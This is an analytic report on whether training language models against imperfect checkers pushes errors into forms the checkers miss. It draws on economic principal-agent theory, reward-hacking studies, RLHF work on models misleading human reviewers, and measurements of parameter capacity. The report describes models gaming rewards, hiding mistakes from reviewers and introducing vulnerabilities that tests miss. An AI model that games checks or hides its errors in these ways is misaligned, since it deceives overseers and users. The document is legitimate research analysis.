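# Which limited resource could make a language model trade care about unchecked errors for avoiding checked ones

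## The claim that avoiding caught errors costs care elsewhere

Developers shape large language models largely by checking what they write. A checker is whatever scores or filters a model's outputs during training or selection, which can be a set of tests, an answer key, a second model that predicts human ratings, or a person who reads the output. Every checker misses some errors, which this report calls uncaught errors, while caught errors are those the checker can detect. Care is any step that lowers the chance of an error, such as verifying a claim or working through an awkward case. One worry is that pressure to avoid caught errors draws care away from uncaught ones, just as a worker paid by the piece may make more pieces but of lower quality, an analogy economists have worked out formally.

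In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model on tasks that require database queries. In one run, they checked the model's code only with unit tests, which run the code on set inputs and compare the results with the right answers. These tests do not reveal SQL injection, a flaw in which a program pastes a user's text straight into a database command, allowing an attacker to type in their own commands. After training, the number of programs that worked rose from 55 to 74 out of 85, while the number that passed a separate detector for the flaw fell from 75 to 5.

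That looks very much like the piece-rate worker's situation, but whether the two are the same depends on how a checker affects a model.

### How a checker shapes a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine those probabilities. The model in the database example has about seven billion parameters. They get their first values when the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and checkers are mostly used after that.

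The simplest use of a checker is as a filter. A developer samples several answers to the same question, discards the ones that fail and keeps one that passes. This doesn't change the model's parameters unless the developer then trains the model to imitate the answers that passed.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters directly. The model produces a batch of answers, and the checker gives each a number called the reward. The training program then computes a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the small change to each parameter that would make high-reward answers more likely. The program applies these changes and repeats the process with a new batch. If the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite or an answer key, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Models trained this way often write intermediate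 reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer, but the check often covers only the answer. For tasks with no automatic check, developers can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect human ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and use its predictions as rewards.

In the tests-only run by Yao and colleagues, a program that failed to run earned −1. Any other program earned

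r = (number of unit tests passed) / (number of unit tests).

This formula doesn't include injection, so two programs that pass the same tests earn the same reward, even if one of them would give an outsider access to the database. Training can still change how secure the code is, but only as a by-product. Safe code becomes more or less common depending on whether the habits that help a program pass its tests tend to come with safe or unsafe code.

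Much of the training that produces coding models has worked this way. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes work with rewards such as unit tests as aimed mainly at making code function or run fast, with security relatively underexplored. The code that models write often works without being secure. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six leading coding agents 450 tasks whose instructions never mentioned security. The agents produced working code on 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the best of them produced code that was both working and secure on only 25%. One agent, Kimi-K3, rebuilt a service that imports uploaded archives. It wrote its own test script, found and fixed a bug with corrupt files, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four hidden security tests because it read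 the uploaded files with a parser that, by default, follows instructions embedded in them.

A year earlier, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable flaws in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote for its tasks. Figures like these show how common uncaught errors are, but not whether training against tests caused them, since nobody ran the same agents without that training. The flaws may instead come from the human code that models learned from.

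### The argument from optimisation pressure

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, presents a more general version of the worry. It examines a plan to hand alignment research (the work of making AI systems behave as intended) over to AI agents, with each generation helping to produce a safety assessment of the next. The researchers worry that such an assessment could be convincing but wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

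The argument starts from tasks that the paper calls "hard-to-supervise" and "fuzzy", which lack clear criteria for success and which human judges assess with systematic errors. An example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more powerful one. Training an agent on human feedback for such work rewards research that looks correct to the reviewers. When a reviewer notices a mistake, the reward falls, and training makes that sort of mistake less likely. Mistakes that reviewers miss don't lower the reward, so training doesn't discourage them. After enough rounds, the remaining mistakes are, in the paper's words, "concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch".

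This claim is hard to dispute, because it requires only a checker with stable blind spots and a training process that responds to that checker. But it describes which errors remain and doesn't establish how many. An agent could finish this training with fewer uncaught errors than it started with, even if most of its remaining errors were uncaught.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that AI-generated research could contain more errors than human research. Agents make mistakes that no human would make, such as naming a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which reveals its purpose to the model under test. They may rely on arguments that no reviewer can follow. They also produce so much research that total errors grow and reviewers hurry. But these points compare AI with people, while the piece-rate worry requires comparing a model under pressure from a checker with the same model without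 that pressure.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) attempted such a comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. For a programming task, they rewarded a model if its program passed the two easiest tests. These tests stood in for human reviewers, who in a pilot had written about 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, human reviewers approved 14 percentage points more of the model's programs, but the number of correct programs barely changed. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the reviewers' rate of mistaken approval rose by 18 percentage points. These results suggest that the model made about as many errors as before, but more of them were hard to spot.

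The result is in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that they think made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and reran it, the results did not support the original claims. The optimisation-pressure argument doesn't depend on that experiment, but the experiment can't be used as evidence for it.

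### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a large set of tasks, 60 of a kind that the checker detects and 40 of a kind that it misses. Training then removes 50 of the 60. That reduction does not by itself show whether the number of errors the checker misses has changed.

| | Caught errors | Uncaught errors | Uncaught share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 40% |
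| Uncaught errors stay the same | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| Uncaught errors fall | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Uncaught errors rise | 10 | 50 | 83% |

The uncaught share roughly doubles in every row after the first. This rise in the uncaught share of the remaining errors is called concentration. It results from removing caught errors faster than uncaught ones, and the optimisation-pressure argument predicts it. Someone who looked only at the remaining errors would have trouble telling the last three rows apart.

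Displacement occurs when pressure to avoid caught errors increases the number of uncaught ones. In the example, only the bottom row shows displacement, because it has more than 40 uncaught errors. A fall to 30 would be spillover, where care that avoids caught errors also avoids some uncaught ones. For instance, a programmer who traces a function line by line to make it pass a test may well notice a missing bounds check.

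Shortfall is the gap between the care that uncaught errors receive and the care they would receive if the checker detected everything. Suppose a complete checker would have reduced the 40 errors to 10. A model with 30 uncaught errors has then benefited from spillover but still falls short by 20. This shortfall is a good reason to improve the checker, but it isn't evidence that the existing checker made anything worse.

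The most ordinary reason for a shortfall is neglect, where uncaught errors receive no pressure. This can happen without any resource being shifted away from them. The table row with 40 uncaught errors before and 40 after shows pure neglect.

Wu and colleagues' benchmark results fit a mixture of spillover and neglect. The agents did best on memory safety, where they wrote working and secure code in 34% of attempts and the defences are local checks that careful code tends to include anyway. They did worst, at under 1%, where security depends on a policy that the instructions never state, such as which data a response may reveal. Wu and colleagues describe the security that appears as a side effect of writing code well. They suggest, without testing it, that the community's focus on training agents to pass tests may explain why other security is missing. When they added one sentence asking for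 secure code, three of the four agents they reran produced working and secure code 16 to 22 percentage points more often, and the share of working code hardly changed. Those three could therefore take at least some of the missing care when asked, with little loss elsewhere.

An agent's repair can also introduce a vulnerability that the original code did not have, as happened in 52 of the 170 security failures in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026). Ten of the 52 were passwords, keys or other secrets written directly into the program. New flaws count as displacement only if the agent would have introduced fewer without the pressure to pass its checks.

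The database experiment does have the right comparison, and the number of programs with the injection flaw rose from 10 to 80 after Yao and colleagues trained their model on unit tests alone. Broken programs that slipped past the detector at the start do not fully explain this rise, because 50 of the 85 original programs both worked and were free of the flaw, compared with 3 after training. This is a severe case of displacement as defined above. The same experiment on other data gave milder results. The share of programs that passed the detector fell from 39% to 35% on a broader set of security tasks, and from 16% to 15% on a set that measured how maintainable the code was. On the maintainability set, working programs rose from 59% to 67% while the uncaught problems stayed almost unchanged, which is close to plain concentration.

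Nobody knows how common the severe case is, because few researchers look for it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving the quality of model-written code and found that only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve.

Even a clear rise in uncaught errors would not show what caused it. The finding of Wen and colleagues, had it held up, would have been a rise with no loss of care, since the errors already existed and had only become harder to see. A model might also deliberately hide its errors to pursue some aim of its own, but that is a different mechanism and needs separate treatment. In the piece-rate story, which is more specific than either, uncaught errors multiply because the model gave its care to the caught ones instead, and that can happen only if it did not have enough care for both.

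Another run in the database experiment makes this hard to take for granted. Yao and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter model with a reward that combined the unit tests and the flaw detector:

r = α × (detector result) + (1 − α) × (share of unit tests passed),

where the detector result is 1 for a clean program and 0 otherwise, and α sets the balance between the two. This time 73 of the 85 programs worked and all 85 passed the detector. Attention to security had cost one working program. On the broader security tasks the cost was about two percentage points for this model, though it was about 15 points for a model with only half a billion parameters, which may mean that something did run short there.

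Avoiding checked errors can take care away from unchecked ones only if both kinds of care draw on the same limited resource. Candidates include parameters, the training signal, the room that one learned habit leaves for another, the tokens a model can use in an answer, and something like a willingness to make an effort. Which of these, if any, is scarce enough to force that trade?

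## The economic model of divided effort and its budget assumption

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the piece-rate comparison a precise economic form by studying an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. A factory that pays by the piece may get worn-out machines as well as poorer goods. A school that pays teachers by test results may get pupils who pass the test but write and reason less well. Whether such a loss occurs depends on a property of the worker's cost of effort, and a language model may not share that property.

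### A worker with two tasks

Suppose a worker puts effort t₁ into a measured task and effort t₂ into an unmeasured one. This effort has a cost to the worker, C(t₁, t₂), which covers things like fatigue and lost time. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate a for each unit of measured effort. The measurement may be noisy, and the worker may dislike the resulting risk to the wage, but in this model the risk is the same however hard the worker tries. It therefore has no effect on the choice of effort, and the worker simply maximises

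a × t₁ − C(t₁, t₂).

The worker adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns. Let C₁ be the cost of a little more effort on the measured task and C₂ the cost of a little more on the unmeasured task. The first-order conditions, which hold at the worker's best choice, are

C₁(t₁, t₂) = a and C₂(t₁, t₂) = 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and need pay only to go beyond it. Under the condition for the unmeasured task, the worker therefore does that task without pay until a little more of it stops being pleasant.

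Now suppose the employer raises the rate a. Solving the two conditions for the change in unmeasured effort gives

change in t₂ per unit rise in a = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²).

C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the cost of effort curves upwards in a way that makes the denominator positive, so the sign of C₁₂ determines whether unmeasured effort rises or falls.

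If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and paying more for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one. For example, a worker who has spent the day on output finds an hour of machine maintenance harder. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) likens these cost effects to the way one feature of an AI system's output can constrain another.

If C₁₂ is zero, the fraction is zero and the unmeasured task is unaffected. C₁₂ is zero when the cost function is separable, meaning it is the sum of one cost for t₁ and another for t₂. Holmström explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), that the employer can then set the incentive for each task as if the other did not exist. A salesperson with separable costs could receive the full value of each sale without becoming less careful about the firm's reputation.

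A negative C₁₂ makes the tasks complements. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach children to think for themselves, then paying for results in basic skills improves both, which is the economic version of spillover.

The cross-effect also determines how strongly the employer should reward the measured task. If the measurement is exact, the best rate is

a = V₁ − V₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂,

where V₁ and V₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The subtracted term is the value of the unmeasured work that the incentive drives out. With separable costs it is zero, and the employer should pay the full value of measured work.

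For most of their results, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the worker's cost depends only on total effort, C(t₁ + t₂). They note that under this assumption, higher pay for one task always draws attention away from others. Because an hour on either task adds the same amount to this cost, any positive pay rate for the measured task leads the worker to abandon the unmeasured one entirely. In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time.

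A limit on total effort is a natural assumption for people, who have only so many hours in a day and get tired. But a language model doesn't get tired, so applying this result to a model requires some other reason why taking care over one error would make it harder to take care over another.

### Wang and Huang's version for AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, supply that reason by assuming that the AI agent has a fixed budget of effort. They conclude that any optimised agent will systematically put too little effort into the qualities its evaluation misses, however its developers train it. On this view, reward hacking results from incomplete evaluation and can't be fixed one case at a time.

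They derive this result from four axioms, which they chose so that no alignment researcher would deny them:

1. The quality of an output has several dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity and security.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent's division of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent divides finite resources between the dimensions, so that its efforts e₁, e₂ and so on add up to at most B.

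A fifth axiom concerns agents that use tools and plays no part in the main result.

Effort on a dimension raises quality on that dimension, with diminishing returns. Wang and Huang write quality as qᵢ = gᵢ(eᵢ), where gᵢ always rises but gets flatter. The developer values each dimension with a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards each checked dimension with a weight rᵢ. The agent then acts as if it were maximising the sum of all the qualities, each multiplied by an effective weight:

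- for a checked dimension, λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- for an unchecked dimension, (1 − λ)wᵢ.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, and 1 − λ measures how much the agent has taken on the developer's real aims. Wang and Huang claim only that an agent's behaviour fits such a sum, not that the agent computes one. They propose to estimate λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

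Proposition 1 compares the agent's division of effort with the ideal one, in which an agent with the same budget uses the true weights. An unchecked dimension never gets more effort than in the ideal division and usually gets less. Total quality, measured by the true weights, is therefore lower.

The proof starts from the ratio of the effective weight to the true weight. This ratio is 1 − λ for every unchecked dimension and a larger value, 1 − λ + λrᵢ/wᵢ, for a checked one. When the agent divides its effort optimally, one more unit of effort brings the same weighted gain in every dimension, since otherwise the agent could do better by moving a unit from one dimension to another.

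Suppose some unchecked dimension got more effort than in the ideal division. Because of diminishing returns, another unit of effort there would gain less than it does in the ideal division. The agent favours every other dimension at least as much, so another unit would have to gain less on those dimensions too. That is possible only if every dimension gets more effort than in the ideal division, which the agent can't manage because the ideal division already uses the whole budget.

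### What the proof takes from the budget

The last step of this argument requires the agent to use its whole budget, B. If the ideal division used only 70% of B, an agent could give more effort to every dimension without contradiction. Wang and Huang rule this out by assuming that more effort always improves quality and carries no penalty until the budget runs out, so an agent has no reason to stop before then.

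The step also requires each unit of effort to go to exactly one dimension. In the formula qᵢ = gᵢ(eᵢ), effort on accuracy improves only accuracy. If a unit could count towards two dimensions, the efforts eᵢ could add up to more than B.

Wang and Huang justify Axiom 4 only by saying that "all inference consumes finite computation" and that B is finite at any given moment, even if it grows over time. This is true, but it doesn't show that computation is scarce. A shopper with £100 has a finite budget and can still buy everything on a £30 list. Wang and Huang name conditions under which their framework fails, such as an evaluation that covers every dimension or an agent that ignores evaluation altogether, but they don't mention a budget larger than the agent needs.

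Axiom 4 also doesn't specify what B measures. It could be the computation behind each token or the number of tokens in an answer, and each would have to be scarce in a different way. Training can also have limits other than computation, such as a cap on the KL divergence between a trained model and its starting point.

Other models of misdirected optimisation rest on similar assumptions. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a robot told to improve only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and raising one attribute leaves less room for the others. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute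 it was told to improve.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) also gives the agent a fixed budget of effort, and the agent does best by using all of it because there is always some way to raise the score with more effort. But in this model, one action can improve several measured features. A student can cheat on the test, look up homework answers online, or study the material, which raises both the test and homework marks. How much the teacher counts each mark then affects whether studying is the best use of the student's effort. So even though the student uses the whole budget, useful work on one mark need not come at the expense of the other.

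Proposition 1 compares the agent with an ideal, so strictly speaking it is a result about shortfall. It also implies displacement, because of another assumption in the effective weights. If the evaluation rewarded nothing, every effective weight would be (1 − λ)wᵢ. These weights are in the same proportions as the true ones, so the agent would divide its budget ideally. Wang and Huang's agent therefore starts with an ideal division of care, and the reward can only make that division worse. A real language model that has learned to write code from human examples starts with whatever attention to security those examples contain.

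### One agent under a cap and under a price

A small example shows how much depends on the budget. It has two dimensions, one checked and one unchecked, and quality in each is the square root of effort. Both true weights are 1, λ is 0.5 and the budget B is 1.

Without a reward, both effective weights are 0.5 and the agent puts 0.5 units of effort into each dimension. Now give the checked dimension a reward weight of 1. Its effective weight becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, while the unchecked weight remains 0.5. With square-root quality, the best division sets the ratio of the efforts equal to the square of the ratio of the weights:

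e₁ / e₂ = (1 / 0.5)² = 4.

The agent therefore puts 0.8 into the checked dimension and 0.2 into the unchecked one. Unchecked quality falls from 0.71 to 0.45, and total quality falls by about 5%. This is piece-rate displacement, since the agent has moved effort from the unchecked dimension to the checked one.

Now remove the cap and charge the agent a constant price p for each unit of effort instead. The agent adds effort to each dimension until the gain no longer covers the price, which gives

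eᵢ = (effective weight / 2p)².

The formula for each dimension contains only that dimension's weight. If p is about 0.35, the agent again puts 0.5 into each dimension when there is no reward. Introducing the reward raises checked effort from 0.5 to 2 and leaves unchecked effort at 0.5, so the agent does more work in total. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's separable case, since a constant price makes the cross-effect zero.

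The change from a fixed budget to a cost per unit of effort is consistent with Kleinberg and Raghavan's observation that every such cost has a fixed budget that would produce the same behaviour, because that equivalence holds for only one scoring rule at a time. In the example, the matching budget is 1 without the reward and 2.5 with it. Under the reward, a fixed budget of 2.5 would also give the unchecked dimension 0.5 units, which is 20% of the total. Unchecked effort is protected under a cost per unit because total effort can grow whenever the reward does.

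Economists already describe AI agents in terms of prices. In Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, an agent chooses a language model and a number of tokens, pays a constant cost c per token, and receives a share α of the value of the result. Quality rises towards a ceiling M at a rate k, so the best number of tokens is

x = (1/k) × ln(αMk / c).

This formula has no cap. Under it, an agent with two separate tasks would choose how many tokens to use on each without regard to the reward for the other. Whether a language model acts more like an agent with a cap or one with a price depends on how the model works and how people train it. Knowing that computation is finite doesn't settle the question.

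The comparison between cap and price keeps λ fixed and changes only the reward. If training also raised λ, the unchecked weight (1 − λ)wᵢ would fall, and unchecked effort would fall with it even under a constant price. That would still count as displacement if uncaught errors rose, but it would happen because the agent cared less about the unchecked dimension, not because a resource had run short.

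### The distortion index

Wang and Huang turn their model into a tool for predicting where an agent will cut corners. For each dimension they define a distortion index, the effective weight divided by the true weight:

Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) if the dimension is checked, and Dᵢ = 1 − λ if it isn't.

Developers could compute the reward weights directly from many reward models and ask experts for the true weights. For example, human raters may struggle to tell an unwelcome correct answer from a pleasing wrong one. A reward model trained on their choices would then overweight user satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the index would predict sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

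If effort is equally productive on every dimension and the true weights are equal, dimensions with a higher index get more effort. Wang and Huang also claim that a checked dimension gets more effort than in the ideal division exactly when its index is above 1. The square-root example contradicts this, because the checked dimension has an index of exactly 1 and its effort still rises from 0.5 to 0.8. When total effort is capped, only the ratios between the weights matter, so lowering the weight on one dimension raises effort on the other. The threshold is correct for an agent that has no budget and whose payoff falls by the same amount for each unit of effort, because effort on each dimension then depends only on that dimension's weight. Proposition 1, however, depends on a budget.

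*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a simplified version of the index. A user supplies a list of quality dimensions and pairs of answers that test them. The software scores how well the reward model separates the answers in each pair, from 0 to 1, and combines the scores so that two pairs scoring 0.5 give a dimension a coverage of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. To calculate a dimension's distortion, the software divides its coverage by that of the best-covered dimension and subtracts the result from 1. If nobody supplies a test for honesty, its distortion is 1. That result can be a useful warning about neglect, but the calculation contains no budget and does not show whether rewarding other dimensions would reduce a model's honesty.

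### When one kind of care serves both

Wang and Huang recognise that the same effort can improve more than one dimension. More reasoning, for example, may improve both accuracy and coherence, so an unchecked dimension can "free-ride" on effort aimed at a checked one. They say this weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it, as long as at least one unchecked dimension is imperfectly correlated with all the checked ones.

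How much spillover weakens the distortion matters a great deal in practice. Suppose the budget is again capped at 1 and half of all checked effort also benefits the unchecked dimension. For simplicity, assume the agent still divides its effort equally without the reward and 80/20 in favor of the checked dimension with it. The unchecked dimension then benefits from 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 units of effort without the reward and 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 with it. Raising the budget by 25%, to 1.25, would bring this back to 0.75. Without any spillover, the budget would have to grow by 150% to make up the loss.

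| | Checked effort | Effort aimed at unchecked quality | Effort that benefits it | Unchecked quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1, no reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Cap of 1, reward | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Constant price, no reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Constant price, reward | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Cap of 1, half spills over, no reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Cap of 1, half spills over, reward | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
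| Cap of 1.25, half spills over, reward | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The fixed shares in the last three rows make the damage look worse than it would be. An agent that could account for the spillover would put all its effort into the checked dimension even without the reward, because each unit there does one and a half units' worth of good. Adding the reward would therefore displace no effort, even though the agent used its whole budget.

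### Three tests for a candidate budget

For a limited resource to produce displacement in the way the piece-rate story requires, it has to pass three tests.

The budget must be binding, meaning that the model uses all of it and would do better with more. Economists measure this with a shadow price, the gain from one extra unit of a limited resource. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a fixed supply of tokens shared between mathematics questions. In its model, the answer to each question starts to improve only after a minimum number of tokens. It then improves quickly, then more slowly, until more reasoning begins to make it worse. When the supply is tight, the shadow price is high and the best policy abandons some hard questions. As the supply grows, the shadow price falls towards zero. Once every question has as many tokens as it can use,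 giving more to one no longer takes anything useful from another.

The resource must also be rival, meaning that a unit spent avoiding caught errors can't also help avoid uncaught ones. Few resources will be wholly rival or wholly shared. Time spent tracing a function may help avoid both kinds of error, but time spent formatting the output to suit a test helps only with that test. The trade-off therefore depends on how much of the extra care that a checker encourages helps only with caught errors.

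Finally, the division of the budget must respond to the checker. A resource can be scarce and rival and still be divided by something that training doesn't affect. In the system that Wan and colleagues built, a separate program allocates tokens to each question based on the predicted length of its solution, so rewarding the language model for correct answers wouldn't directly change the allocation. For a budget inside the model, somebody would have to show that pressure from the checker moves care from one kind of error to the other.

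A resource that fails any of these tests can't force the trade. Uncaught errors might still rise for another reason, such as the model coming to value unchecked quality less.

The capped model also predicts that rewarding the unchecked dimension will hurt the checked one. In the square-root example, rewarding both equally would return effort to an even split and reduce checked quality from 0.89 to 0.71. When Yao and colleagues added a flaw detector to their coding model's reward, the model produced only one fewer working program. For that model on those tasks, either the budget was not binding or the two kinds of care barely competed for it. The larger loss in their much smaller model is closer to what a tight budget would produce.

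### What should happen when the budget grows

If a shortage causes displacement, relieving the shortage should reduce the displacement. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model by enlarging one candidate budget, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the checker causes fewer uncaught errors.

The comparison needs a control at each budget size, because a larger budget may reduce errors even without pressure from a checker. It also depends on the benefit of extra care eventually leveling off. If quality grows as the square root of effort, it never levels off, and the gap between the rewarded and unrewarded agents widens as both budgets grow. A curve with a ceiling, like the one Sreenivas and Larson use, is more realistic because there are only so many errors to avoid.

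Suppose there are 100 possible uncaught errors, the share remaining after e units of care is exp(−2e), and the effective weights are the same as in the earlier example. With a budget of 1, the agent makes about 37 uncaught errors without the reward and 52 with it. With a budget of 3, it makes about 5 without the reward and 7 with it. The reward therefore causes 15 extra errors with the small budget and only 2 with the large one. Because the increase is about 41% in both cases, an experimenter who looked only at the percentage would miss that the larger budget reduces the number of extra errors.

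If displacement doesn't shrink at all as a candidate budget grows, that budget probably isn't the cause. A decrease would be good evidence that it is, though not proof, since more tokens or parameters can change a model's behaviour in other ways.

Wang and Huang conjecture that more capacity could eventually make matters worse, because above some threshold an agent would start using part of its budget to produce work that its evaluators find harder to assess. They give only a partial argument for this and acknowledge its gaps. Unlike in the piece-rate mechanism, the extra uncaught errors would come from an agent with resources to spare.

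Wang and Huang also predict that giving the same model more tools will reduce its quality on the dimensions that aren't checked. Each tool an agent can use adds at least one quality dimension, and so does each pair of tools that interact. Ten tools that all interact with one another would give at least 55 dimensions, and checks that grow in proportion to the number of tools would cover a shrinking share of them. But more tools also create more ways to go wrong, so a decline in quality wouldn't show that care for the checked dimensions had reduced care for the others.

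They leave all such tests to future work and suggest controlled experiments that vary the budget, the number of checked dimensions, the number of tools and the reward weights. An experimenter would have to decide what the budget consists of before varying it.

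## Parameter capacity

Training stores its lasting effects in a model's parameters, which can hold only a finite amount of information, so parameter capacity is an obvious candidate for the limited resource. The hypothesis is that what training stores to avoid checked errors takes up room that would otherwise hold what prevents unchecked ones. In the database experiment, a model that learned new ways to pass unit tests might have had no room left for the habit of keeping a user's text out of the command.

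A loss like this could happen in two ways. The parameters might be full, so that the model can't learn anything new without losing something old. Or training might overwrite something useful while plenty of room remains. Only the first is a shortage of capacity, which would be a reason to expect a bigger model to solve the problem.

### How much the parameters can hold

Researchers measure capacity in bits. One bit is enough to specify a choice between two equally likely options, so specifying one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits (2^11 = 2,048).

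Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of random tokens. Such sequences contain no pattern, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Suppose a sequence has 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. It then carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives the sequence a probability p, a standard compression method can use the model to encode it in −log₂ p bits, so

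stored bits = 704 − (−log₂ p).

A model that shortens the encoding of a sequence from 704 bits to 200 has stored 504 bits of it. The researchers add up the stored bits over a whole dataset and repeat the training with larger datasets until the total stops rising. For GPT-style models, it stopped at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the binary digits used for each parameter from 16 to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

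Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge models store. They trained models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer, then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must hold. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

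*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure, 0.785 bits, for small two-layer models trained to memorise random answers to short questions written like arithmetic problems.

These figures differ partly because the experiments count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, though their models also had to learn the sentences that express them. Each of Song and Ye's examples has a single answer worth about seven bits, while a random sequence contains hundreds of bits. Their models may also have used many parameters to tell the questions apart. The figures also depend on the length of training. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-token measurement in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* and got readings 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000.

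The three estimates differ by less than a factor of five, which is small compared with the gap between any of them and the amount that training against a checker needs to store.

Song and Ye also found that a model's capacity doesn't determine how the model uses it. Some of their small models had enough capacity to memorise every answer in a real arithmetic task, but learned the general rule straight away.

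### How much training against a checker adds

Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, while leaving the original parameters fixed. The most common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the model's weight matrices. For a weight matrix with d₁ inputs and d₂ outputs, an adapter of rank r has r × (d₁ + d₂) parameters. Everything the model learns in fine-tuning has to fit into the adapter, so researchers can change the capacity available for learning by changing the rank.

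*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given answers, the adapters matched full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind. Lower-rank adapters fell behind sooner, as one would expect if they were running out of capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning. Extra capacity did not raise the reward, so capacity did not limit how well the model learned to avoid the errors that the answer check caught.

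Thinking Machines Lab had expected this from a simple calculation. The training used about 10,000 problems with 32 sampled answers each. If each reward supplies at most one bit, the total is

10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits.

The smallest adapter for the eight-billion-parameter model has about three million parameters, which the company describes as almost 10 times the number of bits the rewards supply. The arithmetic is right, but it compares parameters with bits. Tan and colleagues measured 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter in rank-1 adapters on two smaller models, so 2 is a reasonable figure. At that rate, the adapter could hold about six million bits, nearly 19 times what the rewards supply.

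A weakness in the argument is that each update also depends on the text of the sampled answers, and some of that text can end up in the parameters. The 320,000-bit limit applies only to what the rewards can reveal about which answers pass. Tan and colleagues tested this by training the same adapter on 2,000 addition problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same question. Both reached about 94% accuracy, but supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to the training problems and GRPO about 57. The model already got most of these sums right, so GRPO repeatedly rewarded the same correct answers and left a trace of them in the parameters.

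In a second test, the researchers planted secret codes among the training answers. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code and so rarely earned a reward for one. Reinforcement learning can store more information than the rewards alone convey, but in these tests it stored very little. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter's 2.2 million parameters could hold more than four million bits. The 57 bits include only what the model memorized about particular problems, not what it learned about addition in general.

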